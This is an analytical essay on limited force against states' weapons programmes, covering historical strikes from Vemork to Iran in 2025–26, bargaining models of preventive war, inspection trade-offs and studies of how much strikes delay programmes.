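# Limited force against a state's weapons programme: when it restores a balance and when it prolongs instability

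## What it means to enforce a limit by force

Limited enforcement is the use or threat of force to stop or cap another state's weapons programme without removing its government or taking its territory. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The UN Security Council kept Iraq under sanctions and inspection through the 1990s. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026. Some writers now propose similar threats against efforts to build the most capable AI systems.

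An attacker can destroy buildings and machines in a night, but a limit has to hold for years, and it holds only as long as the target does not rebuild. Most of the engineers usually survive with their knowledge, and often so does the material they had already made. The attacker therefore needs the other government to keep choosing not to rebuild, and bombing cannot directly make it do so.

Iran's position in late 2026 is an example. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the June 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged every declared Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that his agency had identified no work since June 2025 to repair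 or rebuild any damaged facility. Judged by the buildings alone, the limit had held. But La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), which quoted Grossi's statement, added that the agency did not know what had become of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had just ruled out any inspection of the bombed sites until the war ended for good, because he suspected that the inspectors really wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. The United States had already gone back to war, among other reasons because Iran was, according to the American ambassador's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), trying to "reconstitute its nuclear program". Grossi's statement does not refute this claim, since he spoke only of the damaged sites. Without inspectors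 on the ground, outsiders have no good way to establish whether it is true.

### Neither arms control nor conquest

In voluntary arms control, each side accepts limits because it gains from the other side's limits, and each can walk away. The target of limited enforcement may also sign a document, sometimes a long and detailed one, but it signs under threat. Conquest ends the target's power to choose, but the conqueror then has to govern the country. An attacker who seeks regime change hopes the new government will not want the weapon. Limited enforcement demands less of the attacker than either, but it leaves the people who wanted the weapon in office.

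Real campaigns do not always stay within these limits. The White House's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 press secretary Karoline Leavitt listed four American aims in Iran: to destroy its missiles and missile industry, to annihilate its navy, to stop its allied militias from destabilising the region, and to guarantee that it never obtains a nuclear weapon. The list did not include a new government, but according to Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026), the opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Trump called on Iranians to take over their government. The war's declared aims are mostly those of limited enforcement, though the navy and the militias already stretch the term, but its conduct makes it harder to classify.

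The mildest form is sanctions tied to inspection, in which trade stays closed until inspectors confirm that the programme has stopped. The next mildest is sabotage. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of Iraq's nuclear programme, mentions covert attacks on scientists, on equipment bound for Iraq and on the software that ran Iran's centrifuges. Sabotage can be deniable, which makes it easier for the target not to retaliate.

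A single open strike gives up that cover but is more certain to destroy its target. An attacker who strikes repeatedly also commits to returning whenever the programme recovers, as Israel's Begin Doctrine, its policy of denying hostile neighbours the bomb by force, implies. In the most far-reaching form, a victor makes disarmament a condition of peace without occupying the country, as the Security Council did to Iraq in 1991 with Resolution 687. Attackers also combine these forms. In Iran the United States has followed air strikes with a naval blockade, and on 1 December 2026 mediators were still trying to revive talks after months of deadlock, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

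### Preventive and pre-emptive force

A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that the striker believes is imminent. A preventive strike is meant to stop a more distant danger, usually because the striker expects to be in a worse position later. Nearly all limited enforcement is preventive, since a half-built reactor poses no imminent threat. Governments nevertheless prefer to call their strikes pre-emptive. Israel used that term for its attack of February 2026, although it confirmed that it had planned the operation with Washington for many months. Chatham House takes that planning as a sign of a preventive war.

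Most of the legal argument depends on this difference. The United Nations Charter forbids force between states, with two exceptions. Under Article 42 the Security Council may take military action if it considers that sanctions would be, or have proved, inadequate, even if the danger is still distant. Under Article 51 a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend that right to an attack about to begin, but on Chatham House's account only where the enemy has readied its forces and decided to use them, as Egypt had when Israel struck first in 1967. Chatham House calls this "anticipatory" self-defence. It reserves "pre-emptive" for cases in which both sides expect war and race to strike first, and considers force unlawful in those cases. A preventive strike without the Council's authority falls outside both exceptions. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad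 Bellum Under Strain* (2025) applies the same rules to Israel's strikes of June 2025 and finds that neither exception covered them. The rules also conflict with military effectiveness. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011), a study of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities, found that the strikes that delayed a programme came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, which is when the law gives them least support.

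### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making this material is the hardest part of most programmes, and there are two ways to do it.

One way to make material for a bomb is to enrich uranium. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are the fissile kind, uranium-235, and nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238. Centrifuges repeatedly spin uranium in gas form and draw off the lighter part, which raises the share of uranium-235. The percentages used to describe enrichment understate how much of the separation has been done. If no uranium-235 is lost in the process, the total number of atoms containing the original 7 falls from 1,000 to about 190 at 3.67 per cent, the ceiling in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It falls to about 12 at 60 per cent and about 8 at 90 per cent, the usual level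 for a weapon. A plant that has reached 60 per cent has therefore removed almost all the atoms it needs to remove. Breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so, thus depends on its existing stock of enriched uranium as well as the number of working centrifuges.

The same arithmetic shows why Iran's missing uranium matters. The IAEA estimates that one bomb requires roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which fits the agency's estimate that the stock could yield up to ten weapons if enriched further.

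The other route is plutonium. In a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the spent fuel in a step called reprocessing. Some reactors use heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. These reactors can run on natural uranium, so a state that builds one can skip enrichment. That was why the Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War.

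The plutonium and uranium routes to a bomb present an attacker with very different targets. A reactor is a large, fixed building that takes years to construct, so one raid before it starts up can close the plutonium route for a long time. Centrifuges fit into ordinary halls or tunnels, and a state can spread them over several sites. It can also move enriched uranium by lorry before an air raid.

### What inspectors check

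Safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections by which the IAEA checks that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The state declares what it has and where. Inspectors study the design of each plant, measure the material, compare the results with the state's records and return at intervals. Cameras and seals provide monitoring between visits. If nothing interrupts this routine, the agency has continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is and how much there is. Safeguards give other governments warning and give a compliant state a way to prove its compliance, but they do not physically stop a state from diverting material.

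Force can interrupt that record. Iran declared the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due there the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Seventeen months later, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). The statement reflects a gap in the agency's knowledge and is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything, but it will do little to reassure an attacker who tends to assume the worst.

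### A restored balance, and three tests

At best, limited enforcement could restore a balance, meaning that neither side expects a shift in power large enough to give it a reason for war. The attacker must stop expecting the programme to come back, and the target must stop expecting the attacker to exploit its weakness. A year without fighting is weaker evidence of a balance than it looks, because both governments may be rearming. Three tests help to distinguish a balance from a pause in the conflict.

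*Delay* is how much later the target could have the weapon because of the action. Measuring it requires an estimate of how fast the programme would otherwise have gone, which is often the least reliable number in the argument. Delay also varies with the target's skill. Braut-Hegghammer expects a state that has mastered the technology to rebuild sooner than one still at the research stage.

*Resolve* is the target's desire for the weapon, and force can weaken or strengthen it. Leaders may conclude that the bomb is not worth pursuing, or that only a bomb will prevent another attack. Outsiders usually have to infer resolve from budgets, orders and, occasionally, captured files.

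*Further force* is what the attacker then had to do to keep the limit in place, such as more strikes, a blockade or years of patrols. It is the easiest of the three to observe. One success can commit the attacker to ongoing military action, and Braut-Hegghammer doubted that repeated strikes could offer a lasting solution.

The tests can give different results for the same event. President Trump said that the June 2025 strikes had set Iran's programme back by several years, which would be a good result on the test of delay. Eight months later the two allies attacked again. The State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) describes the new war as "only the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict". Whether or not that is correct as law, it implies that the 2025 strikes did not restore a balance.

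### The main episodes

The table covers nuclear, chemical and conventional limits. Some entries fit the definition loosely, because French garrisons stayed in several Prussian fortresses after 1808, Allied troops held the Rhineland after 1919, and the Norwegian raids were part of a war for Germany's complete defeat. The table leaves out the raids on nuclear sites during the Iran–Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War.

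| Date | Target | Means | Declared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1808 | Prussia | Convention imposed by France after a war | Cap the army at 42,000 men |
| 1856 | Russia | Peace treaty after the Crimean War | Keep warships and naval arsenals off the Black Sea |
| 1919 | Germany | Peace treaty after the First World War | Cap the army at 100,000 men, as a first step to general disarmament |
| 1942–43 | Heavy-water plant at Vemork, Norway | Sabotage and bombing by the Allies and the Norwegian resistance | Keep heavy water from Germany's nuclear programme |
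| 1981 | Osirak reactor, Iraq | One Israeli air strike | Deny Iraq a nuclear weapon |
| 1991–2003 | Iraq | Ceasefire terms, sanctions, inspections, air strikes | Remove chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and longer-range missiles |
| 2003 | Libya | Sanctions, and talks under implied threat | End nuclear and chemical weapons programmes |
| 2007 | Reactor at al-Kibar, Syria | One Israeli air strike | None at the time |
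| About 2010 | Centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | Sabotage by software | None; no state claimed the attack |
| 2013–14 | Syria | Threat of US strikes, then supervised destruction | Eliminate chemical weapons |
| June 2025 | Iran | Israeli and US air strikes | Keep Iran from a nuclear weapon |
| From February 2026 | Iran | US and Israeli air strikes, then a US naval blockade | Destroy missiles and navy, curb allied militias, rule out a nuclear weapon |

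### Why the evidence can disagree

Even the number of cases is open to dispute. Braut-Hegghammer finds arguably three discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure, while Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, finds more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when nuclear sites or materials were targeted in states without nuclear weapons. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, counts 16 attacks because it includes raids made during wider wars. It covers attacks that states made or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000, and finds that states are more likely to attack when they expect the other side to use the weapon or behave aggressively. A bombed programme that later speeds up may therefore have belonged to an unusually determined government from the start. Bargaining models avoid this selection problem by deducing what rational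 governments would do, but they have to assume what those governments know and want. Histories of imposed treaties cover decades, but they concern armies and fleets, which are easier to count than centrifuges. Captured records come closest to showing what leaders intended, and scholars have them for Saddam Hussein's Iraq largely because an invasion ended his rule. For Iran since June 2025, they have satellite images, which show roofs and roads but not the inside of tunnels, and an account of its uranium that stops on the day the bombing began.

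## What bargaining models predict

Bargaining models are mathematical games in which two governments make offers and threats, and each does what is best for it given what the other will do. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever holds it, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of it. War is then worth 0.4 a year to each side. Because peace preserves the fifth that war would destroy, many peaceful divisions would give both sides more than 0.4. The models start from the question of why rational governments would ever fail to agree on one, which James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

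Governments may go to war because they don't know enough about each other. They hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, so one of them may demand too much and get a war that neither wanted. War can also break out between governments that know everything about each other, because a state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise not to use that power later, which is known as the commitment problem. Fearon also considered disputes over things that nobody can divide, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that these are commitment problems too.

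Powell uses the years before the Second World War to distinguish uncertainty from the commitment problem. Britain spent much of the 1930s unsure what Hitler wanted. As British ministers became surer of his aims, they became less willing to meet them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating him. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning Hitler's aims should have made a settlement easier. Learning more about a weapons programme can also make a settlement harder, because the information reassures a rival only if the programme turns out to be limited.

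In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. On his reading, German and Austrian leaders in 1914 had reason to fear Russia's growth even if Russia never invaded, because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans. A Russian promise to hold back there would have been better for all of them than war, but nobody could have enforced it, so it was not worth proposing. By the same logic, a government might bomb a neighbour's nuclear programme without believing that the neighbour would ever use the weapon. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attackers tend to expect aggression or use of the weapon, so the model probably captures only part of their motive.

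### How large a shift brings war

Powell's version of the model yields a simple threshold. Let p be the rising state's present chance of winning a war, and D how much that chance will grow before the next round of bargaining. War permanently destroys a share d of the prize, and the winner keeps the rest.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) a year. If it waits, it will face a rival who could expect (p + D)(1 − d) from a war. It must then offer that much to keep the peace, and it keeps only 1 − (p + D)(1 − d) for itself. The rising state can try to make waiting attractive by giving up the whole prize in the first round. But if both governments are patient, meaning that they care almost as much about distant years as about this one, a single round's gift counts for next to nothing against all the rounds that follow. Fighting then beats waiting when D(1 − d) is greater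 than d, or in other words when

D > d/(1 − d).

The present balance of power, p, drops out of the comparison.

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, d is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.25. If the rising state starts with a 0.3 chance of winning, fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year to the declining state. If the declining state expects its rival's chance to rise by 0.4, waiting leaves it 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so it fights. If it expects a rise of 0.2, waiting leaves it 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60, so it does not fight.

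The threshold rises with the share of the prize that war would destroy. It is about 0.11 when war destroys a tenth of the prize and about 0.43 when it destroys three-tenths. When war destroys half, no possible shift is large enough to reach it. A government that expects a short war with little destruction therefore has reason to fight over a much smaller programme than a government that expects a ruinous one.

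These figures depend heavily on how the modeller treats costs and patience. In Fearon's original model, each side pays a one-off cost for fighting, and the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight it puts on next year relative to this year. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, so very patient governments would fight over almost any expected loss of power, which most real governments plainly do not do. Powell avoids this result by assuming that the damage from war lasts forever. His threshold also rises if the governments are less patient. In the example, it rises from 0.25 to about 0.31 when δ is 0.9, because the rising state's first-round concession then has some value.

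Outsiders cannot measure D or d, and the governments concerned can only guess at them. In the model, what matters is the size and speed of the expected shift compared with the destructiveness of war. Scholars disagree about how often real shifts pass the threshold, and the model cannot settle this. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, but he also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive worries rarely cause a war on their own. Fearon himself thinks such worries made Berlin much more willing to risk war in 1914.

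Speed matters because a state that grows slowly can offer enough at each stage to keep the peace. In another of Fearon's models, which Powell re-examines, two states bargain over territory that itself brings military strength. They never fight as long as each small concession shifts the balance only slightly. Fighting becomes possible when a feature of the terrain, such as a mountain pass, gives its holder a sudden jump in strength. Powell shows that if war does lasting damage, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), the same fraction as before, for fighting to occur, and he doubts that territory often produces one so large. A first nuclear weapon may well produce a jump of that size. Having most of what it needs for a bomb gives a state some leverage, but probably much less than the finished weapon would.

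### What a limited strike changes

A limited strike works by reducing D, the expected shift. In the example, a raid that cuts D from 0.4 to 0.2 brings it below the threshold, so the declining state no longer has a reason for war even though the programme survives. The target also gains. War would have given it an expected 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 a year, whereas growing by 0.2 in peace gives it 0.40.

Schram (2021) builds a dynamic model around this idea in *Hassling*, his term for low-level military action that weakens a rising state without full war. He finds that when a state's rise has ruled out every peaceful bargain, hassling can prevent a preventive war and preserve resources that the war would have destroyed. His examples are Israel's raid on the Syrian reactor in 2007, American involvement in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russia's operations in Ukraine from 2014. However, the United States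 launched a full invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Russia did the same in Ukraine in 2022, so those two cases are better evidence that hassling can postpone a war than that it can prevent one.

The declining state will give up only a limited amount to slow the shift in power. In the example, it would give up at most 0.04 a year to hold the shift down to 0.2, the difference between 0.60 in peace and 0.56 from war. Stopping the growth altogether would be worth 0.20 a year. A strike that prevents half the growth is therefore worth only a fifth as much as one that prevents all of it.

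*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds a trade barrier to the standard model and contrasts it with hassling. The barrier costs both sides money without reducing D, the shift in power. It may still weaken the motive for war, because it shrinks what the two sides have to fight over. By this logic, sanctions that keep centrifuge parts out of a country have some of the same effect as a strike. A general embargo has that effect only if the lost income slows the weapons programme.

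Self-restraint, like a raid, can leave the target better off than war would. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to limit its own sources of strength to avoid an attack. The rising state in the example would do better to hold its growth just under 0.25 than to grow by 0.4 and provoke a war. But such a limit protects the state only if the other side can see the limit and expects it to last.

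### The price of striking again

When the programme recovers, the expected shift returns to 0.4 and the declining state again has its reason for war. A government that relies on limited strikes must therefore consider how often it will have to repeat them. Invented numbers can illustrate the comparison between repeated strikes and a war that ends the programme for good. The attacker loses 2 units from each strike and 8 from the war, and it values a loss next year at nine-tenths of the same loss today.

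If each strike delays the programme by two years, an endless series of strikes costs 2 + (2 × 0.81) + (2 × 0.81²) and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − 0.81), or about 10.5, more than the single war. If each strike delays it by five years, the series costs 2/(1 − 0.59), or about 4.9, less than the war. The two policies cost the same when each strike delays the programme by about two years and nine months.

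| Policy | Cost if next year counts for 0.9 of this year | Cost if next year counts for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike every two years, for ever | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| Strike every five years, for ever | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| First strike buys five years, each later one two years | 8.2 | 17.9 |
| One strike that buys five years, then war | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| War now | 8.0 | 8.0 |

A target that has lost one plant may bury the next or spread it over several sites, so the first strike may well delay the programme for longer than later ones. If the first strike delays it by five years and each later strike by only two, striking indefinitely costs slightly more than immediate war at the 0.9 rate. Both cost more than striking now and going to war when the programme comes back, which has a total cost of about 6.7. A rational government with these costs would choose the limited strike while fully expecting a war later.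 For a more patient government, shown in the right-hand column, immediate war has the lowest total cost even if every strike delays the programme by five years, because such a government gives more weight to the cost of all the later strikes.

The table makes war look better than it is by assuming that one war ends the problem. If the next government also wanted the weapon, the attacker would have fought the war and would still have to start striking again.

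Powell makes a similar comparison for deterrence, adding the cost of armed forces, which many bargaining models leave out. With that cost included, a state may prefer to fight if the long-term cost of deterring an attack exceeds the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat. He treats this as a cause of war separate from shifts in power. It fits a state that has contained a hostile neighbour for years with patrols, bases and blockades and sees no end to the expense.

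In the models of Fearon and Powell, the winner of a war takes the whole prize for good, so the commitment problem disappears because the loser has nothing left to bargain with. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. Their objection applies especially to limited enforcement, since a bombed state that keeps its government can break any promise it makes afterwards. An attacker who concludes that the programme will always come back has a reason to go after the government itself, even if it started with narrower aims. Leventoğlu and Slantchev model war as a series of battles and find chances to settle throughout, so escalation is not inevitable, but they also find that the desirability of peace itself creates a commitment problem.

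### When a visible ability to strike backfires

In *When Deterrence Fails*, a later working paper on hassling, Schram (2020) finds conditions under which getting better at limited strikes leaves an attacker worse off.

 The paper is dated earlier only because the journal article on the first model came out the following year.

In the new model, the rising state first chooses how large a programme to build. Its rival sees the programme and then accepts it, goes to war, or destroys part of it at some loss to itself. The rising state can partly judge the rival's skill at such strikes from past raids, exercises and announced weapons. It cannot see the rest, such as a secret cyberweapon or the rival's willingness to use it, so it does not know exactly how large a programme will provoke a war. A rival that is poor at limited strikes will go to war over a smaller programme than a more skilled rival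 would, because it cannot easily cut the programme down.

In one of Schram's worked examples, a rising state faces a rival that has a 20 per cent chance of being a poor striker and an 80 per cent chance of being a good one. On the model's scale, a poor striker goes to war over any programme larger than 0.625, and a good striker over any programme larger than 0.675. Building up to 0.675 would gain the rising state only 0.05 against a good striker and would bring a 20 per cent chance of war, so it stops at 0.625 and there is no war.

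Suppose the rival visibly improves, and the two limits rise to 0.65 and 0.825. The rising state can now gain 0.175 by accepting the same one-in-five risk of war, and it does so. A rival that is a poor striker then goes to war, while a good striker faces a programme so large that, even after striking, it does no better than it would have done in a war. Before the improvement, the good striker did better than that. Schram calls this effect emboldening.

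A rival that becomes better at striking can also end up worse off without a war, because it becomes more predictable. If the public part of its skill grows until the private part hardly matters, the rising state can judge the rival's reaction more closely and needs a smaller margin of safety. In Schram's example, the programme grows from 0.625 to 0.70, and a good striker's payoff falls from 0.525 to 0.475.

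Schram proves that, within his model, better capability makes every type of rival worse off or no better off only through emboldening or predictability. Better capability often helps. For example, a state that could wreck any programme with almost no loss to itself might discourage others from starting one. Schram suggests that the United States may have invested too much in limited strikes since the Cold War, and he interprets Iraq's conduct before 2003 as a case of emboldening. Both suggestions depend on what rivals would have done if the United States had been worse at such strikes, which nobody can observe.

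### Attacking on suspicion

Schram assumes that a state can see its rival's programme. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, summarise a 2014 model by Debs and Monteiro that focuses on hidden arming. If a state could perfectly observe its rival's decision to arm, it could deter the rival by threatening certain punishment, and no preventive war would be needed. When the decision is hard to observe, the rival may arm in the hope of escaping notice. The state then cannot treat a lack of evidence as proof that its rival has not armed, and it may attack a country that has not done so.

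A failed search may prove little, as an invented example shows. A government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its neighbour is building a weapon, and its spies would detect a real programme 30 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the probability of a programme falls only to about 41 per cent. If the government attacks whenever that probability exceeds 40 per cent, it will attack, and in most such cases the neighbour will have no programme. If the spies would detect a real programme 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 9 per cent.

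### What inspectors find out

Coe and Vaynman ask why states do not solve this problem more often by letting inspectors in. In their model, a monitor wants to prevent a target from arming. In each round the monitor either takes a costly action, which ends the game, or offers a settlement. The target chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, it can still invest in arming. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, both players know at once. If it fails, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the target is open. The monitor never gets a false alarm.

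Without a deal, the target arms and stays closed to inspectors, and the monitor either tolerates this or fights. The target stays closed because openness would weaken it in a war. Coe and Vaynman point out in the appendix to their article that it is not trying to hide its plans, since both sides already know that it will arm. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of secret arming than it may seem.

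In a deal, the monitor makes better offers as long as the target does not arm, and withdraws them if it finds that the target has cheated. A deal without inspectors relies on satellites, spies and intercepted messages. It is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

As before, δ is the weight on the next round. S is the surplus the two sides together save by avoiding arming and war, and it limits the reward the monitor can offer. G is how much better off the target would be if armed than if caught and punished. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is the largest reward at stake multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because arming succeeds and becomes obvious or because it fails and the monitor notices.

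With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.02, S = 1 and G = 3, which are again invented values, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.02 = 0.25. If the detection probability is 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171, which is less than the temptation, so the target would cheat and there is no deal. If the detection probability is 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.333, and a deal is possible. The minimum detection probability for a deal is about 0.2.

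The minimum detection probability also depends on the model's other values. If λ, the chance of arming in a round, doubles to 0.2, the minimum rises to about 0.47. An attacker therefore needs better monitoring if its bombs leave experienced engineers alive, because their skill keeps λ high. If G falls from 3 to 2, however, a detection probability of 0.1 is enough. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a technically proficient state, for which a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than a limit of zero. A state that already has a hundred gains less from a few secret extra weapons than a state with none gains from its first.

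Inspectors make arming more likely to be detected. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the target was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the monitoring state would see any arming at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. Neither side would be militarily worse off, and both would save the cost of arming and war.

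But inspectors may also learn where the air defences are weak, which officers are unhappy and which buildings are worth bombing. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting dilemma the transparency-security trade-off: inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal what an attacker needs to know. A deal with inspectors must therefore meet a security condition as well. The target can expel the inspectors and start arming, so the deal must give it at least what it would expect from doing that. The monitor can attack while the country is open, so the deal must give it at least the value of such an attack. Both minimum claims have to fit within what there is to share:

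1 + δW + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

W is the value to the monitor of attacking an open target, N is what the target can expect once armed, and V is what it can expect if it closes itself and its first attempt to arm fails. The right-hand side is the value of the whole prize over all rounds, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. Suppose attacking a closed target is worth 8.5 to the monitor and leaves the target 0.5, and an armed target could expect 3.5. The surplus is then 1 and the gain from arming is 3, as in the earlier example. The target could expect about 0.78 from expelling the inspectors and arming, so the monitor can keep at most about 9.22 in any deal. If the inspectors' discoveries raise the value of an attack from 8.5 to more than 9.22, the monitor would rather attack than keep the deal. The target can foresee this, so it does not let the inspectors in.

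Previous strikes may make this condition harder to meet, because a government that has just been bombed has good reason to think that inspectors' reports will guide the next strike. Gharibabadi cited a version of this fear as the reason for keeping inspectors out of Iran's bombed sites, though it may not have been the real reason. Threats also bring compliance only if the target believes that punishment will stop once it complies, and the difficulty of convincing it of this is known as the assurance dilemma.

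Coe and Vaynman's model treats invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and counter-arming as strategically equivalent, and each of them ends the game. This is a large gap for studying limited enforcement, because the model can help to show when a deal could replace force, but not whether a limited strike would settle the matter or lead to another. Their evidence for the trade-off comes from Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but three are too few to establish how often the trade-off blocks agreements elsewhere.

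The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to examine. Plants that make fissile material are usually large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without touring a country's military bases. Turning the material into a weapon is quick, takes little space and resembles ordinary explosives testing, so a ban on that step alone would require far more intrusive visits. The trade-off also depends on the country, because inspectors learn few secrets at civilian-owned plants in a country with a free press, but many more where the army runs the plants and protects the regime. Coe and Vaynman expect capabilities that closely resemble civilian ones to be the hardest to limit. For example, a state can count another's warships from a distance but cannot easily tell a cyber weapon from ordinary software.

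## What counts of past attacks and laboratory games show

In a bargaining model, the case for a limited strike depends on how long it delays the programme, and the modeller chooses the length of that delay. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann used the historical record to examine whether each of 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 had delayed the target's progress towards a bomb. They counted only cases in which a state attacked a facility connected to a weapons programme in order to slow that programme, and they separated peacetime strikes from raids made during a wider war.

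The peacetime strikes modestly delayed the targeted programmes. The wartime raids achieved less, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important buildings were. Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded that advocates of bombing had overstated its effect and sceptics had understated it.

### Raids in wartime

Germany's reactor research relied on heavy water from a single plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. This made the plant an obvious target, but the Allies needed several attempts to disrupt the supply, as Fuhrmann recounts. A British commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to ship heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry in Lake Tinn. Losing a few months of heavy water production delays a bomb by the same amount only if nothing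 else is holding up the programme. Germany surrendered in 1945 without ever running a working reactor, so nobody can say how much the raids contributed to its failure.

The attacks of the Iran–Iraq War are harder still to interpret. Days after Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iranian jets returning from another raid attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor and slightly damaged it. From March 1984 Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr, which Iran was building with West German help. Fuhrmann describes these raids as part of a broader campaign against economic and industrial targets. If Iraq was mainly trying to damage Iran's economy, its raids are weak evidence of how well force delays a bomb.

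In the 1991 Gulf War the United States meant to destroy Iraq's nuclear plants. Many of its bombs, most of them unguided, missed, and some plants survived because American planners did not know they existed or where they were. Guided bombs have since made aiming much less of a problem, but planners still need to know where a site is.

### Strikes in peacetime

A peacetime attacker can wait for a good target. When Israel struck Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, each country had one main facility and neither was close to a weapon. The delays that followed were therefore partly due to how vulnerable these programmes were. Kreps and Fuhrmann warned in 2011 that many of the conditions behind past successes were missing in Iran, which had already spread its programme over several sites.

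The sixteen attacks also provide far fewer than sixteen independent pieces of evidence. All the attacks that Fuhrmann lists on states without nuclear weapons targeted just four programmes, those of Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Only four of the attacks took place outside a wider war, and three of those were on Iraq. One of the three, an American missile strike in 1993, was meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, although it also seriously damaged one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium.

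The count stops in 2007, and the strikes on Iran would be hard to add to it. A researcher could count the strikes of June 2025 as one attack, as two (one Israeli and one American), or as a separate attack on each site. The attacks of February 2026 would be a new peacetime case if the fighting had ended in 2025, but a wartime case if, as the State Department maintains, it never did.

Every estimate of delay also depends on a guess about what would have happened without the strike. Suppose a bombed state still has no weapon ten years later. If it would otherwise have needed six years, the strike delayed it by at least four, but if it would have needed twelve, the ten years without a weapon are not evidence of a delay. The range of plausible guesses is widest for a programme at an early stage, which might have sped up, stalled or lost its funding even without a strike. Early strikes may well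 work best, since the target has fewer buildings and less experience, but their effect is the hardest to measure, which weakens the study's finding in their favour.

Early strikes also have the weakest legal case, so Kreps and Fuhrmann expect them to face the most censure. Waiting would strengthen that case but give the target time to build more plants.

### Which programmes governments attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps had earlier used statistics to examine when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear programmes of countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. An attack or a serious plan was more likely if the two states had fought each other before, if the government building the programme was highly autocratic, and if the two governments' foreign policies diverged.

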